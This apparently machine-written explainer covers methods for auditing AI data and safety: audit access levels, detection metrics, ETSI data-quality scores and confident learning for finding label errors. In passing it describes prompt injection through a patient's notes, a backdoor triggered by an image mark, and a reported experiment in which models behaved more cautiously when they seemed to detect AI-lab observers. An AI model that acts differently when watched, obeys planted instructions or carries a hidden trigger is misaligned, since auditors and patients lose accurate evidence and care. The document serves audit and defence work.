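# Methods for auditing the data quality and safety of AI systems

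## What an AI audit is and what its results can show

An AI audit is a structured check of a dataset, a model or a deployed system against stated criteria, with the findings reported at the end. Companies audit their own systems before release, buyers audit products they are considering, and journalists, academics and regulators audit systems already in use. Audits range from looking for mislabelled pictures in a dataset to testing whether a chatbot will help someone plan a cyberattack.

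Any audit has four parts: the object the auditor examines, the criterion it has to meet, the evidence the auditor gathers, and the finding. In an invented example, a hospital wants to buy a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier flags chest X-rays that appear to show a collapsed lung so that a radiologist looks at them first. The package also includes an assistant, built on a language model, that drafts the written report.

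The object of an audit of the classifier is the exact version the hospital would install, say version 2.1. The criterion is that it flag at least 90% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flag at most 5% of other scans. To gather evidence, the auditor runs 1,000 of the hospital's past scans through it and compares its answers with those of two radiologists. The finding might be that, among adults X-rayed on the hospital's fixed machines, version 2.1 flagged 93% of the collapsed lungs and 4% of the other scans. This finding would not cover children or scans from the portable machines on the wards.

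The hospital's other concerns need different checks. For example, the vendor may have trained the classifier on an archive in which software inferred the labels from old reports. A label error, meaning an example whose recorded answer is wrong, can teach the classifier a mistake. If the test scans have the same errors, the test score won't reveal the mistake, so someone has to check the data.

Even perfect labels would not help if the portable machines produce greyer images than any in the archive. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, and the auditor has to test for it with images from those machines. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. Here, it would test whether the assistant obeys an instruction, typed into a patient's notes, to leave the collapsed lung out of the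 report. An attacker might also have planted a backdoor in the classifier, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. If a small mark in the corner of an image makes the classifier answer "normal", the classifier can still pass every accuracy test in which no image has the mark.

What an audit examines matters as much as which checks it runs. The classifier could flag a scan correctly and the hospital's software could still fail to show the radiologist the flag. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on audits of how AI components work together, about a third of them on healthcare. It cites an earlier count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. Aerospace auditors, by contrast, test the whole system for system-level faults.

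### Audits, evaluations, assurance and certification

People use "assessment", "evaluation", "audit" and "verification" loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for all four when outsiders do the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the last three separately. An evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it, and verification is confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit, which may use both, is a systematic process for establishing whether stated information is accurate or whether the system or organisation meets a standard. By these definitions, the hospital's auditor is evaluating when running 1,000 scans and verifying when checking the vendor's claim to have trained on scans from twelve hospitals.

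Assurance is the wider work of producing and communicating evidence that a system meets its requirements. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), includes consulting, training and technical testing in the assurance market. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats auditing as a relatively mature specialism within assurance.

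Certification goes further than a finding because a body issues a mark stating that a product, process or person meets a standard. An audit can supply the evidence for the mark. The roadmap distinguishes certification from accreditation, in which a national body confirms that a firm is competent to test or certify. In late 2024 DSIT found no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance in the UK, and a year later the government still thought the market too immature to benefit fully from certified processes or accredited firms. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks, so a certificate for version 2.1 of the classifier would be weak evidence about version 2.2.

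Audits can also be internal or external. The developer's own team carries out an internal audit, usually to find faults while there is still time to fix them. An external audit is done by outsiders, such as an audit firm, a regulator's appointed body, academics or a civil society group. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that companies rarely publish the results of internal audits and that the public does not regard these audits as independent. External auditors have more credibility, though how much depends on who pays them and who controls publication. They also tend to see less of the system than the developer's team does.

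### What the auditor may inspect

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditor access into four kinds and lists the techniques each permits. The table adds what each kind of access would mean for the hospital.

| Access | What the auditor may inspect | Checks it permits | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | Answers to inputs of the auditor's choosing | Test sets, hand-made attacks, automated attacks that need only the answers | Run past scans and count the errors |
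| Some internals (grey-box) | Also, for example, the probability behind each answer | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide | Find scans the classifier only just got right |
| Model weights (white-box) | All the model's numerical parameters and internal signals | Stronger attacks, study of internal mechanisms, further training to bring out dormant abilities | Search the model for a mark that turns a flag into "normal" |
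| Training data, documents and staff (outside-the-box) | Data, code, development records, internal test results | Checks of data and methods, tests aimed at known weak points | Look for wrong labels in the training archive |

The last row is a different kind of access from the rows above it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that white-box access typically leaves out the training data. An auditor with all of the classifier's weights could therefore study how it works in detail and still have no way to check the labels it was trained on.

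*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors need at least access to a system's outputs, because outputs give concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. Casper and colleagues think this access is too little for a rigorous audit, mainly because there are far too many possible inputs to test, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Black-box methods, which rely on outputs alone, have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), backdoors and adversarial examples (inputs altered on purpose to make a model fail). The two positions are compatible, and both seem right for the hospital. It should refuse to buy a classifier it cannot run on its own scans, and it should not treat a good result on those scans as evidence that no backdoor exists.

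Researchers do not always use the access labels in the same way. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes further training on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. An audit report is therefore more useful if it lists what the auditor could do than if it gives only a label such as "grey-box".

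Charnock and colleagues also treat information and time as separate parts of access. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less in 2025. A rushed auditor can miss a dangerous ability because there is no time to draw it out, or overstate a danger and have no time to repeat the test.

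Auditors' access limits what they can responsibly claim. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to make this limit explicit. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks with the system, rely heavily on what the company tells them, and can report that they found no evidence of a given danger. At the next level, they spend months gathering direct evidence and might report that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules. They could still miss a training run that the company had concealed. The top two levels would address deliberate deception, but Brundage and colleagues did not consider them feasible as of January 2026.

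### Detection rate, false-positive rate and ROC-AUC

A developer trains a model by adjusting its parameters until its answers fit a training set, then measures its performance on a test set of examples kept out of training. A model can memorise its training data, so if test questions or answers get into that data, which is called contamination, the score partly measures memory. Contamination can happen by accident, for example, when a patient has two X-rays taken a week apart and one ends up in each set.

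Suppose that 100 of the hospital's 1,000 test scans show a collapsed lung and 900 do not. The classifier flags 93 of the 100, so its detection rate is 93%. It also flags 36 of the 900, so its false-positive rate, the share of sound items that a test wrongly flags, is 4%. The chance that a flagged scan shows a collapsed lung depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the patients scanned. Because only 100 of the test scans show a collapsed lung, the result fits a true detection rate anywhere from about 86% to 97%. The auditor can therefore report that the classifier scored above the required 90% on this test, but cannot yet be confident that its true detection rate meets the requirement.

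The classifier gives each scan a score, and the hospital flags scans that score above a threshold it chooses. A lower threshold catches more collapsed lungs but also raises more false alarms. A ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. This area equals the probability that a detector scores a random bad item above a random good one.

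A detector might score two scans with a collapsed lung at 0.9 and 0.6, and three scans without one at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each scan that has a collapsed lung with each that doesn't gives six pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three scores for scans without a collapsed lung, and the 0.6 is higher than two of them, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector would get 1.0.

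Auditors also use these measures to evaluate their own tools, since a program that looks for wrong labels or backdoors is itself a detector whose "bad items" are the wrong labels or backdoored models. ROC-AUC is useful for comparing such tools because it does not depend on a threshold. But the hospital will run its classifier at one threshold, and two classifiers with the same ROC-AUC can have quite different detection rates at the 5% false alarm rate the hospital will accept.

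### What a test with no failures supports

Sometimes an auditor runs a test many times and sees no failure at all. The true failure rate may still be above zero, and a short calculation gives an upper limit for it. Call the true rate *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

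(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. With 300 clean trials the limit is 3/300, or 1%, so the auditor can report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, all 300 trials would be clean slightly less than 5% of the time.

A failure rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 500 failures a year at a hospital that runs 50,000 scans through the system. Thirty trials without a failure support only the claim that the rate is below 10%, and a claim of below one in a million would take about three million failure-free trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the rate to about 1.6%. Output testing therefore quickly becomes impractical for rare and serious failures, which is one reason auditors want to look inside the model.

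The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use, and real tests often violate these assumptions. Scans from the same patient are not independent, so 300 scans from 60 patients provide less evidence than 300 independent trials. Three hundred clean results on scans from the fixed machines put no limit on the classifier's failure rate on scans from the portable ones. A backdoor is the extreme case. The bound covers only the kind of scans the auditor sampled, but an attacker who knows the trigger can put the mark on as many scans as they choose, including all of them.

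Testing a language model can change its behaviour, so the trials may not resemble real use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes black-box results as faithful to how a system would behave in practice. That is reasonable for an X-ray classifier running on the right scans, but harder to defend for a language model. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an August 2026 experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, which kept the tasks the same and varied who the model was told it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers when told they were talking to employees of AI labs. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies,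 wants auditors to sample models' behaviour when the models do not appear to have detected that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that reviewing random samples of use does not help anyone anticipate new problems.

### How the field developed

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published one of the best-known early audits. It examined COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, and reported racial bias in its scores. Over the next few years researchers proposed that developers document their datasets in datasheets and their models in model cards. In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues published a framework for internal audits before release. New York City later required bias audits of automated hiring tools.

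General-purpose models then changed what auditors examine, because a language model may do thousands of jobs rather than the single job of a hiring tool. Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits as of January 2024, and the outside audits they knew of for leading models relied mainly on black-box access. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, launched AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits of the top AI companies, as Kahn reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

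On 6 July 2026, Illinois's governor signed a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It requires developers of these models to undergo independent audits every year, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the campaign group Transparency Coalition. In September, California's governor signed two bills that create a state registry of auditors and set out how outside organisations may assess AI systems, according to CIO Dive.

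In December six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary, and as Stan noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

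## Scoring a dataset against quality standards

Before the hospital buys its classifier, it may want to know how good the vendor's training archive is. A data quality standard divides quality into properties, such as completeness, and defines a formula for each, usually the share of records or values that pass a check.

*Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a technical report from the European standards body ETSI, defines 18 of these metrics. Compliance with the report, numbered TR 104 180, is voluntary, but ETSI recommends turning its definitions into a formal specification. The working group behind it also built an open-source tool that scores any dataset on all 18 metrics, according to *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026).

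Eight of the metrics describe the values themselves: completeness, accuracy, consistency, integrity, precision, reliability, uniqueness and redundancy. Timeliness, availability, coverage, lineage and traceability concern whether people can use the data and find out where it came from. Label quality, measurement bias and representation bias matter most for training AI, while anonymity and confidentiality deal with privacy.

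Some of the 18 scores overlap. Redundancy is the share of duplicate records, and uniqueness is 100% minus that share. Lineage and traceability both measure how many important data items have a documented history. An auditor who averaged all 18 would count some faults twice.

### Five formulas and a worked example

For a dataset with *N* records and *M* required columns, five of ETSI's formulas are:

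- Completeness = values present ÷ (*N* × *M*)
- Uniqueness = distinct records ÷ *N*
- Coverage = categories present ÷ categories that ought to be present
- Label quality = labels that match an expert-checked reference ÷ labels checked
- Re-identification risk = 1 ÷ *k*

The *k* in the last formula comes from k-anonymity. A single detail such as age or postcode rarely identifies anyone, but several together may. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of these details in it appears in at least *k* records, so *k* is the size of the smallest group of records that share a combination.

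Suppose the vendor's archive had only six records. The last column, which is not part of the archive, shows what two radiologists concluded when the auditor asked them to reread the scans.

| Scan | Age | Postcode area | Machine | Archive label | Radiologists' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30–39 | 10 | Fixed | Normal | Normal |
| B | 30–39 | 10 | Fixed | Collapsed lung | Collapsed lung |
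| C | 30–39 | 10 | | Normal | Collapsed lung |
| D | 60–69 | 20 | Fixed | Collapsed lung | Collapsed lung |
| D | 60–69 | 20 | Fixed | Collapsed lung | Collapsed lung |
| E | 60–69 | 20 | | Normal | Normal |

The archive should have 30 values and two are blank, so completeness is 28/30, or 93%. Both blanks are in the machine column, where completeness is only 4/6, or 67%. Uniqueness is 5/6, or 83%, because scan D appears twice. Label quality is also 5/6, because the radiologists disagree with the label on scan C, but it falls to 4/5 once the auditor removes the duplicate.

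The hospital uses fixed and portable machines, but the archive lists only fixed ones, so its coverage of machine types is 50%. Adding one scan from a portable machine would raise coverage to 100%, even if the archive held a million scans from fixed machines.

Age and postcode area divide the records into two groups of three, so *k* is 3 and the re-identification risk is 33%. But two records in the older group are the same scan, so that group contains at most two patients and the risk is at least 50%.

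ETSI gives 5% as an example of an acceptable risk, which requires groups of at least 20 records. However, for a group of *k* records, 1/*k* is only the chance of picking the right record. In one of ETSI's examples, two people share an age band and a postcode area, and ETSI concludes that an attacker has a 50% chance of identifying either person's medical condition. But both records list flu, so the attacker would learn the condition for certain.

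### How counting rules change a score

ETSI's integrity score is the average of completeness, accuracy (here, the share of values in a valid range or format) and consistency (the share of records that break no rule). ETSI calculates it for ten customer records with five columns each, or 50 values. Two ages and one email address are missing, so 47 of the 50 values are present and completeness is 0.94. One of the ten records repeats another, so consistency is 0.90.

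The accuracy figure is wrong. Four of the 47 values present are invalid (an age of 150, two malformed email addresses and an invalid date), which leaves 43 valid values. ETSI gets 42 because it also counts the missing email as invalid, having already subtracted it as missing. It does not double-count the two missing ages.

| Counting rule | Accuracy | Consistency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI's published working | 42/47 | 9/10 | 91.1% |
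| Missing email counted once | 43/47 | 9/10 | 91.8% |
| As above, but dividing by all 50 values | 43/50 | 9/10 | 90.0% |
| Missing email counted once, customer number included when looking for duplicates | 43/47 | 10/10 | 95.2% |
| Share of records with no fault of any kind | – | – | 40.0% |

The mistake changes the score by less than one percentage point. Other choices matter more, and several are defensible. ETSI's written formula divides by total values, while its example divides by the 47 that are present. The repeated customer has a different number in each record, so a program that compares entire rows would find no duplicate. If a model can use only complete, correct records, the relevant figure is four out of ten. Two companies could honestly report 90% and 95% for the same table, so an audit report should give the counts and rules behind any percentage.

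### ETSI's two case studies

ETSI tried the metrics on two public datasets. The first, C-MAPSS, contains NASA's simulated sensor readings from jet engines that run until they fail. ETSI used a file with 20,631 rows covering 100 engines. The second, UCI Adult, comes from a 1994 US census survey, and researchers use it to train models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. ETSI scored the dataset's 32,561 training records.

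| Metric | Engine data | Census data |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 100% | 99.1% |
| Consistency | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 100% | – |
| Integrity | 100% | – |
| Precision | 100% | – |
| Availability | 100% | – |
| Timeliness | 99.4% | – |
| Reliability (variation in one sensor) | 0.051% | – |
| Measurement bias | +2.5 units | – |
| Traceability | 75% | – |
| Redundancy | 100% for three sensors | – |
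| Uniqueness | – | 99.93% |
| Coverage | – | 100% |
| Label quality | – | 100% |
| Re-identification risk | – | 100% |
| Confidentiality | – | 0% |
| Representation bias (women's rate ÷ men's) | – | 0.36 |

Markovic described the engine data as complete, accurate and steady over time. The completeness score is well supported, because ETSI checked all 26 columns and found no blanks. The evidence for the accuracy score is much weaker. ETSI had no true temperatures to compare with, so it checked that 192 readings from one sensor on one engine each lay within three standard deviations of their average. A sensor that read one degree too high throughout would also have scored 100%. ETSI also gives the sensor's normal range as 640–645 °C in one place and 640–645 degrees Rankine in another. On the Rankine scale, the average reading would be about 84 °C.

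ETSI based the timeliness score on simulated delays because a stored file has no arrival times. It drew 1,000 network delays from a bell curve with a mean of 50 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 20, and counted those over 100 milliseconds as late. Six were late, as the assumed curve predicts, so the score does not describe the dataset.

The census counts are easier to confirm because YData's *Census report*, a separate profile of the same records, also lists 4,262 missing values and 24 duplicate rows. But some of the perfect scores come from narrow checks. For label quality, ETSI confirmed that all 153 people with capital gains above $50,000, less than 0.5% of the records, have the high-earner label. Coverage is 100% because all five race categories appear, and it would still be 100% if one of them had only one member.

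The formula gives a privacy risk of 100% because age, race, sex and country can single out one record, which makes *k* equal to 1. This result assumes the attacker already knows the person took part in the survey. Someone who is unique among the respondents may share those details with many people who were never interviewed. The confidentiality score of 0% is expected for a research file that anyone may download.

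### What the census income gap can show

About 31% of the men in the census data are high earners, compared with 11% of the women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives 0.36, and ETSI treats anything below 0.8 as possible evidence of bias. The threshold comes from US employment practice. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) explains that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advocates a rule that a minority group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the majority's. That rule concerns employers' selection decisions, whereas the ratio here describes what people earned.

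ETSI had set out to ask whether the data under-represents or over-represents particular races or genders. The ratio cannot answer that. Imagine three surveys, each of a country with 1,000 men and 1,000 women:

| Invented survey | High earners among men | High earners among women | Ratio | Women's share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal country, nobody missing | 300 of 1,000 | 108 of 1,000 | 0.36 | 50% |
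| Unequal country, half the women missing at random | 300 of 1,000 | 54 of 500 | 0.36 | 33% |
| Equal country, most high-earning women missing | 300 of 1,000 | 85 of 785 | 0.36 | 44% |

An accurate record of an unequal society gets the same score as a badly skewed record of an equal one. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) similarly reports that, in experiments on software that looks for unusual cases, removing some of one group's unusual cases from the data had much the same effect as a real difference between the groups.

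*Representation Bias in Data* (2022) uses "historical bias" for inequality that already exists in the world and "sampling bias" for choosing whom to include non-randomly. The two need different remedies. If a survey shows women earning less than men because it missed high-earning women, the developer needs more data. If the survey is accurate, more interviews will reproduce the gap, and the developer has to decide whether the model should learn from it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) likewise argues that a dataset in which women earn less than men may be accurate.

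ETSI's own figures provide better evidence of a sampling problem in the census data, since only 10,771 of the 32,561 people, or 33%, are women. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019) found that men outnumber women at every age and that the women are much more likely to be in their early twenties, which it attributes to biased sampling.

Even so, 33% is not conclusive. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), the dataset includes only people over 16 who worked at least some hours and had an income above $100. Those conditions could exclude more women than men, so the right comparison is with everyone in the US who met them in 1994. The dataset's survey weights, which estimate how many people each respondent represents, might help. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) uses them to adjust the overall share of high earners from 24.1% to 23.9%, and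 an auditor could adjust the share of women in the same way.

The size of the gap also depends on where the dataset's creators set the income threshold. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Retiring Adult* that $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994 but the 89th among women. They rebuilt the dataset with exact incomes, varied the threshold from $6,000 to $70,000, and found that models' accuracy and the gaps between groups changed substantially. At $50,000, a standard model correctly classified 93% of women and 85% of people overall, but a model that labeled every woman a low earner would have been correct for 89% of the women.

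### What averages hide

Under 1% of the census values are missing, but the gaps are concentrated in three columns, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that roughly 7% of people have at least one missing value. A developer who deletes incomplete records would lose all of these people. Completeness can also be wrongly scored at 100%, because the dataset marks gaps with a question mark. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* warns that common software reports no missing values unless the user specifies that the mark means a missing value.

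An average score across all labels can hide a high error rate on the most important cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 archived scans show a collapsed lung, but 20 of those are labeled normal. If every other label is right, 98% of the labels are correct, yet a fifth of the collapsed-lung scans are mislabeled. The hospital should ask for a separate score for each diagnosis.

Combining different metrics makes this worse. A dataset with perfect completeness and consistency but an accuracy of 40% would score 80% for integrity, although most of its values are wrong. A minimum score for each metric would expose the problem.

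### Which metrics need outside information

Software can count blanks and duplicates using little more than the dataset. Most of the other metrics depend on something the dataset does not contain. Accuracy needs true values or known physical limits, timeliness needs system logs, coverage needs a list of what should be there, and traceability needs provenance records of where the data came from and what happened to it. Even completeness needs a rule for blanks that are correct, since someone who has never worked has no occupation to record. ETSI acknowledges much of this and notes that checking the census incomes properly would require something like tax records.

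Checking labels takes experts, who are expensive, so auditors usually check only a sample. Algorithms can suggest which labels to check first. In ETSI's example, seven of ten labels for road users in images are correct, a score of 70%. With only ten labels checked, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, but ETSI's formula doesn't include a margin of error. The score also depends on the overlap required between each label's box and the reference box. One of the three incorrect labels had the right category but an overlap of 0.88, just below the required 0.9. A requirement of 0.85 would have raised the score to 80%.

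The reference used to check labels can also measure the wrong thing. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* points out that the data behind ProPublica's audit of COMPAS records whether people were arrested again, not whether they committed another crime. Where police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, the gap between the two can differ by race. An auditor who checked every label against arrest records might find no errors and still know little about reoffending.

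A dataset's documentation can also be wrong. In a widely used German credit dataset, one code covers single men and also women who are or have been married. The original documentation wrongly assigned each code to one sex, an error that counting blanks or duplicates would not reveal. Researchers continued to use the codes to extract borrowers' sex for years after a correction appeared.

### Judging data by what it is for

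ETSI accepts that quality depends on use. It suggests giving more weight to reliability for industrial data and to bias and privacy for data about people, but does not specify the weights. Other standards define quality by the intended use. Under ISO/IEC 5259, an international series on data quality for analytics and machine learning, data is good when it meets the requirements an organisation has set for a particular context. Its measures include representativeness, relevance and balance, which an auditor can assess only by knowing what the model will do.

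CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (CEN/CLC/TR 18115, 2024) compares the quality characteristics in ISO/IEC 5259 with those in older standards and links them to European law. This overview is useful for finding the right standard, but it does not include a test of its own.

The METRIC framework for medical data has 26 dimensions of data quality, 14 of which can mostly be measured in numbers. For those 14, Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Hub*, assembled a library of 60 metrics, each with a card that covers its formula, prerequisites and pitfalls. They consider computing all 60 neither efficient nor informative, so they provide a decision tree for each dimension that selects a few suitable metrics based on facts about the project.

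The first question in the tree for accuracy is whether a ground truth exists, such as repeated measurements or a trusted reference. If it does, the user can measure how closely the data agrees with it. If not, one option is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the errors are. According to its card, entropy ignores the size of the errors, so a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high has an error entropy of zero. ETSI was less cautious with the engine sensor, where a check without a ground truth produced an accuracy of 100%.

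Becker and colleagues demonstrated the process on a public set of heart recordings. They made versions that differed in their balance of sexes, recording devices or diagnoses, and computed the chosen metrics for each. They also argue against using a model's performance as a measure of its data's quality. Adding scans from portable machines, for example, might lower a classifier's average score while making it more useful on the wards.

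### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems to be fit for purpose. These systems include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers need procedures that cover where the data came from, how they prepared it and whether it has biases likely to harm people's safety or rights. They must also take account of the setting where the system will operate.

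The article sets no percentages, so a completeness of 99.1% neither passes nor fails. The vendor's archive could have no blanks and still be unrepresentative of a hospital that takes many of its X-rays on portable machines.

Checking for bias often requires processing sensitive information, because an auditor cannot compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing which group each person belongs to. A 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the legal basis for some of this processing, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

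The same amendment postponed Article 10, which had been due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Article 10 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. The hospital's classifier would probably belong to this later group.

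Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that these dates are fixed whether or not the EU's harmonised standards are ready. A developer who follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. ETSI's technical report is not a harmonised standard, so a high score on its metrics does not create that presumption.

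## Finding wrong labels, duplicates and leaked test questions

When a dataset is too large to check by hand, such as a vendor's archive of several hundred thousand scans, auditors use software to pick out the items most likely to be faulty, and people then check those. Auditors have well-developed methods for finding three kinds of fault: wrong labels, near-duplicate records, and test questions that have leaked into training data.

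### Confident learning, step by step

Confident learning is a method for finding label errors. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) described it in *Confident Learning* and released it as free software called cleanlab. It needs only the dataset's existing labels and a model's estimate of how likely each example is to belong to each class.

The estimates must be out-of-sample, meaning that they come from a model that did not train on the example in question. Otherwise the model may have memorised a wrong label and will simply repeat it. The auditor splits the dataset into, say, four parts, trains a model on three of them and records its predictions for the fourth. After four rounds, every example has an out-of-sample prediction. Here are invented results for ten scans:

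| Scan | Archive label | Model's probability of a collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 0.02 |
| 2 | Normal | 0.05 |
| 3 | Normal | 0.05 |
| 4 | Normal | 0.10 |
| 5 | Normal | 0.30 |
| 6 | Normal | 0.48 |
| 7 | Collapsed lung | 0.70 |
| 8 | Collapsed lung | 0.55 |
| 9 | Collapsed lung | 0.45 |
| 10 | Collapsed lung | 0.05 |

Next, the auditor calculates a threshold for each class, which is the average probability that the model gives the class among the examples with that label. The threshold is 0.83 for normal, based on the six scans labelled normal, and 0.44 for collapsed lung, based on the four labelled as collapsed lungs.

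The auditor then assigns each scan to the class whose threshold it reaches. If a scan reached several thresholds, it would go to the class with the highest probability. A scan that reaches none, like scan 5, is not counted.

| | Probably normal | Probably collapsed lung | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled normal | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Labelled collapsed lung | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The suspected errors are the two scans whose likely class differs from their label. Scan 6 is labeled normal, but its 0.48 probability of a collapsed lung is above the threshold for that class. Scan 10 is labeled as a collapsed lung, but has a 0.95 probability of being normal. Separate thresholds matter because this model's predictions are less confident for collapsed lungs. If the auditor had flagged every scan where the model's top answer differed from the label, they would have missed scan 6 and flagged scans 9 and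 10.

The table can also be used to estimate the total number of errors. One in five of the counted "normal" scans looks wrong, which scales up to 1.2 errors among all six "normal" scans. One in four of the others looks wrong, which adds 1 error, so the estimate is 2.2 errors in ten labels.

Finally, radiologists review the flagged scans, starting with those where the model most strongly favours another class, so scan 10 comes first. They might find that scan 6 does show a collapsed lung and the archive was wrong, but that scan 10 shows one too, visible as a thin rim of air that the model missed. Deleting both scans without looking would then have thrown away a correctly labelled and unusually useful example.

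The method assumes that the chance of a labeling mistake depends only on the true class. Northcutt and colleagues think this is reasonable for many datasets, since people confuse leopards with jaguars far more often than with bathtubs. The assumption is doubtful for X-rays, because a radiologist is much more likely to miss a small collapse than a large one.

### How often the flags are right

Northcutt and colleagues tested confident learning on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after changing 20% of the training labels to wrong ones. The method found 86–88% of the wrong labels, and 67–70% of the labels it flagged were wrong.

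Real errors are usually rarer, and the flags can then be much less reliable. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten widely used datasets. They showed flagged items to five online workers each and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, but the figure varied enormously:

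| Dataset | Contents | Flags checked | Flags confirmed | Estimated label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 classes | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 2,500 | 75% | 10.12% |

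The audit estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten datasets. This figure is a minimum because nobody checked the labels that the software had not flagged.

Many of the false flags were hard but correct examples. One was a tightly cropped photograph of part of an old sewing machine, and another showed an airplane from inside its cockpit. In Amazon reviews, the 2019 version of the method made mistakes on sarcasm because its simple text model treated sarcastic praise as sincere. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors the method identified in CIFAR-10 did not match well with those that people recognised.

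Correcting the labels did not change how models ranked on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. But Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models had learned to reproduce some of the labelling mistakes, which raised their scores on the original labels. On the corrected ImageNet labels, the small model ResNet-18 would outscore the larger ResNet-50 if the prevalence of mislabelled test images rose by 6%. A buyer who compares two classifiers on a badly labelled test set could therefore pick the worse one.

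### Wrong answers in language-model benchmarks

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions or tasks with an answer key, so a wrong answer in the key is a label error. Auditors can look for these errors by comparing the answers of many models. On a sound question, stronger models should match the key more often than weaker ones. If they match it less often, the key may be wrong.

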